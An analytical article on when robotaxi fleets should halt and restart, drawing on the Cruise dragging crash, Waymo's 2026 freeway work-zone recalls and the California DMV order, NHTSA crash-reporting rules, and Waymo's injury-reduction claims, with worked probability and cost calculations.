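After a collision, the reason a car should stay still may be outside the view of its sensors. Paragraph 6.1.3.3.2 of UN Regulation No. 185 covers this situation, and UNECE lists a proposal to clarify it in the accompanying guidance. The proposal describes an exception for when a vehicle has to be moved before anyone can verify the operational state of its driving system, which implies that the vehicle should normally stay put until that check is complete. The exception is sensible for a car that stops on a railway crossing. The proposal would also let an appropriate user take over, and clarify that a "road safety agent", presumably including a police officer, may be allowed to drive the vehicle manually.

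Even if a car's driving system works, someone or something has to establish that nobody is under the car or touching it before it moves again. The Cruise car could still steer and accelerate after it hit the pedestrian, and it dragged her when it drove on.

The industry published its own guidance in March 2025, 17 months after the Cruise crash. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle* (2025), from an industry consortium, divides a crash into five stages and concentrates on the one immediately after impact. It recommends ways for a vehicle to decide what to do at that stage and for companies to evaluate its behaviour. Compliance is voluntary.

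The decision itself can be simple. Suppose that blocking the lane while help looks under the car costs *B*, and that moving with a person trapped is 200 times as bad. If the probability that someone is trapped is *p*, the expected costs are

waiting: *B*

moving: *p* × 200*B*

so waiting is right whenever *p* is above 1/200, or 0.5%. If moving were 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be 0.1%. In the fast lane of a motorway, blocking the road might cost 50 times as much as on a city street, and the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 25%.

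The same sum can also test whether a check is good enough to release the car. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone is trapped, and a remote agent who looks through the car's cameras would miss a trapped person one time in ten. If the agent reports that nobody is there, the remaining chance is

(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95) = 0.52%

This is still just above the threshold on a city street, so the car should wait for someone to look underneath in person, unless the longer wait would cost more than *B*.

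### When one car's fault is every car's fault

Checking one car doesn't settle whether the others should keep driving, because they all run the same software. A company that finds a dangerous fault can suspend its whole service or restrict the operational design domain to exclude the circumstances in which the fault matters. Either kind of stand-down needs a rule for ending it.

Cruise kept its fleet running after its October 2023 crash on the grounds that such an event was extremely rare. This was a weak argument because the unusual part of the crash was how the pedestrian came to be in front of the car. The rule that made the car drive off afterwards applied to any collision with a small object that the software located at the car's side, and nobody knew how often the software would get the location wrong.

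A single event also gives a very poor estimate of a rate. If a fleet has had one such crash in 5 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one crash per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles.

### Waymo's freeway work zones

Waymo restricted its freeway driving three times in 2026 because its cars kept driving into lanes closed for construction. According to NHTSA, the first incidents in the June recall happened in Phoenix, where cars missed signs for closed ramps and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes from the adjacent lane by driving between the cones.

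| Restriction | What led to it | What allowed or would allow a restart | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | One entry on 11 April and five on 19 April, in Phoenix | Measures that included better awareness of freeway closures | Seven entries on 18 May |
| 19 May | The seven Bay Area entries, with other events | Finding and addressing the root causes; software updates from 16 June | Freeway driving resumed from 25 June; eight entries from 1 October to 6 November, then three on 9 November |
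| 11 November in California, then nationwide | Repeated entries, and an attempt to pass police who were slowing traffic | Proof to the California DMV that the cars handle such hazards reliably | Restriction still in force at the end of November |

The June recall covered 3,871 driving systems. The filing attributed the entries into construction zones to cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the priorities were wrong, a car may have detected the cones and driven between them anyway, perhaps to avoid a hazard it rated as worse. As with the school buses, the filing doesn't specify whether the priorities came from a learned objective or from written rules.

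Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected it might be inside one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. All cars capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June.

The entries in the autumn led Waymo to install another software update on 6 November, meant to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked with cones.

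The California DMV issued its order on 11 November. The order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited three cars that had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles until an officer swerved in front to slow it down. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates these events to 5 and 6 November. The Burlingame cars may therefore be among the eight earlier entries, or one of the accounts may have the date wrong.

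Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere to "evaluate our performance", Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall over traffic officers and another over closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, Rivers writes. At the end of the month, the only remedy for the closed-lane recall was keeping the cars off freeways.

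### What evidence justified each restart

The condition for ending the April restriction seems to have been too narrow. The Phoenix cars had missed signs for planned closures, so Waymo improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures. The Bay Area cars then entered closed lanes in a different way, through a line of cones. A condition based on the hazard would have required the cars to stay out of any closed lane, however they came upon it.

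In May, Waymo set itself the better condition of finding and addressing the root causes. But the NHTSA filing describes what the new software does without giving test results. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after the first cars got the update and four days before the last ones did, though it may have returned only updated cars to freeways.

Nine days is too short to prove such a fix through ordinary driving. If entries happen at random, once every *D* days on average, the chance of none in *t* days is

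*e*^(−*t*/*D*)

This falls to 5% when *t* is about three times *D*. The June filing lists entries on three separate days within 38 days, or about one every 13 days, so the cars would have had to drive normally for about 38 days without an entry to give reasonable confidence that the rate had fallen at all. They were off the freeways for most of the time between the update and the restart, so Waymo must have relied on something else, such as simulation or drives with a specialist at the wheel. Either could be good evidence, but outsiders can't judge it unless Waymo publishes the results.

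The update of 6 November failed within three days. Even three days without an entry would have been weak evidence that it worked. The eight earlier entries came about once every 4.6 days, so an update with no effect would have had about an even chance of the same result. Showing an improvement would have taken at least two weeks, and longer if several cars tend to enter the same closure together.

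Even a long period without incidents is limited evidence that a fix worked. The closed-lane recall lists incidents from 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none before then, the June fix may have looked successful all summer. The problem could have returned because Waymo drove more freeway miles, because the roadworks were different in autumn, or because Waymo changed the software again. The school-bus defect also began with a change to another part of the software. Evidence from an old version is therefore weaker after each release, and the company has to repeat its tests.

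Driving past closures on purpose would produce evidence faster than waiting for chance encounters. Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. If those cars drive a twentieth as many miles per day as the service did, they would need 280 days to encounter as many closures by chance as the service would in two weeks. If they sought out closures instead, 300 passes without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the risk of entry was below 1% per closure. The company would have to vary the closures, because 300 passes of the same cones would provide little evidence about how the cars respond to a ramp sign in Phoenix.

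According to Potter, the California DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars reliably recognise and properly handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other dangers before the DMV lets them back on freeways. This requirement is broader than either of Waymo's own conditions, and the decision now rests with the DMV rather than the company that loses money during the pause. The order therefore works like a latched stop for the fleet. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, but the DMV has set no public figure for how reliable the cars must be.

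### Incident reporting

Regulators can order a halt or question a restart only if they know what has happened. In the United States, the main source is an NHTSA order that requires companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes it as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. For automated driving systems, the current rules are:

- Within five days, companies must report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or leads to a vehicle being towed.
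- By the middle of the following month, they must report other crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or it struck something.

Mandatory crash reporting worked as intended after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The report prompted an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

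But the order defines a crash as a physical impact, so a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the school-bus investigation began with media reports instead. By then, Waymo's engineers had at least 25 days of incidents to review. The company must still report a safety defect once it identifies one, but in the case of the freeway work zones, that took from 11 April to 17 June.

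Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, which is only partly reassuring. If each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11. A system that waits for collisions can therefore miss a serious hazard for some time, and the first collision reported may be one that killed a road worker.

NHTSA rejected a requirement to report near misses because it would increase the burden on companies. It estimates the current reporting burden at 19,208 hours a year, about ten full-time jobs across the industry. Reporting every near miss could multiply that, since companies would have to decide what counts as one. Requiring reports only for a short list of clear events, such as entering a closed lane or passing a school bus with its stop arm out, would avoid most of this difficulty.

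The rules also exempt companies from reporting many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while standing still, and companies must still report serious crashes of this kind. But if a robotaxi often stops in awkward places, the first sign might be a series of minor rear-end crashes, and regulators would no longer see most of those.

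### How commercial targets can delay a halt

A company loses money every day it keeps its cars off the road, while other people suffer much of the harm if it keeps them running. Suppose a halt would cost $100,000 a day, and continuing to operate brings a 1% daily chance of a death. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020, which makes the expected harm $116,000 a day, so the company should halt. But if it expects to bear only half of that cost, through compensation and lost business, it compares $58,000 with $100,000 and keeps operating.

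A company with a growth target has more to lose from a halt. According to a headline in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars, and a long pause could delay that. But a serious crash can ruin a company, as Cruise's history suggests, so managers also have a commercial reason to stop early.

Waymo sometimes kept operating with a known fault, though no published document shows that a commercial target delayed any of its halts. Its safety committee decided on 30 October 2025 to fix the school-bus defect, and the last cars got the new software 18 days later. NHTSA records citations up to 14 November. Austin's school district asked the company to stop driving when pupils travel, and Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether it had done so or planned to. By contrast, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area entries.

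Money may explain the difference, because pausing twice a day during school hours would have affected far more trips than leaving the freeways. Waymo may also have judged the school-bus defect less dangerous. Its cars could still detect and avoid children while passing a bus, and its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall.

A company can reduce the pressure by deciding in advance what will trigger a halt. It could, for instance, take its cars off freeways after two entries into closed lanes within 30 days and require a named safety official to approve their return. Like a stop condition in a car, this threshold is a yes-or-no test that lost revenue can't outweigh. The recall filings name the committees that made Waymo's decisions but give no such thresholds.

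### The case for continuing

Waymo argues that its cars prevent injuries, so taking them off the road also reduces safety. It says they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. Potter reports that the 82% figure covers the company's rider-only miles, which are driven without a human driver in the car.

The comparison divides the number of crashes by the distance driven and sets the result against an estimated rate for comparable human drivers:

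reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per million miles / human crashes per million miles)

If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles, an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with 0.72. If Waymo's fleet drives a million miles a day, and people would otherwise make the same trips with human drivers, suspending the whole service would cause about 3.3 extra injury crashes a day. Only a very harmful defect would justify a long suspension.

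The result depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Human drivers crash at different rates on different roads and at different times of day, so the benchmark has to match where and when the robotaxis drive. Drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, while a robotaxi company has to report most of its own, so analysts have to estimate the difference. Waymo chose the methods and did the analysis itself, and NHTSA says its crash-reporting programme isn't currently designed to support normalised comparisons. Still, moderate errors in the benchmark wouldn't reverse an 82% reduction. There is much less data on deaths, because American drivers average only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

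Even if the figure is exactly right, it is an average over all of the cars' driving, so it can't show that they are safe in a particular situation. Suppose 2% of their miles were on freeways, where they crashed twice as often as human drivers, and they crashed 86% less often than human drivers on other roads. If human drivers had the same crash rate on both kinds of road, the overall reduction would still be 82%.

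The comparison is therefore a good reason not to shut down a whole fleet over a fault that affects a small part of its driving, but it does little to justify continuing that part. When Waymo's cars stopped driving on freeways in November, they kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, so Waymo kept most of whatever safety benefit they bring. A full calculation would also count the risk of longer trips on those streets, which have junctions and pedestrians that freeways don't.
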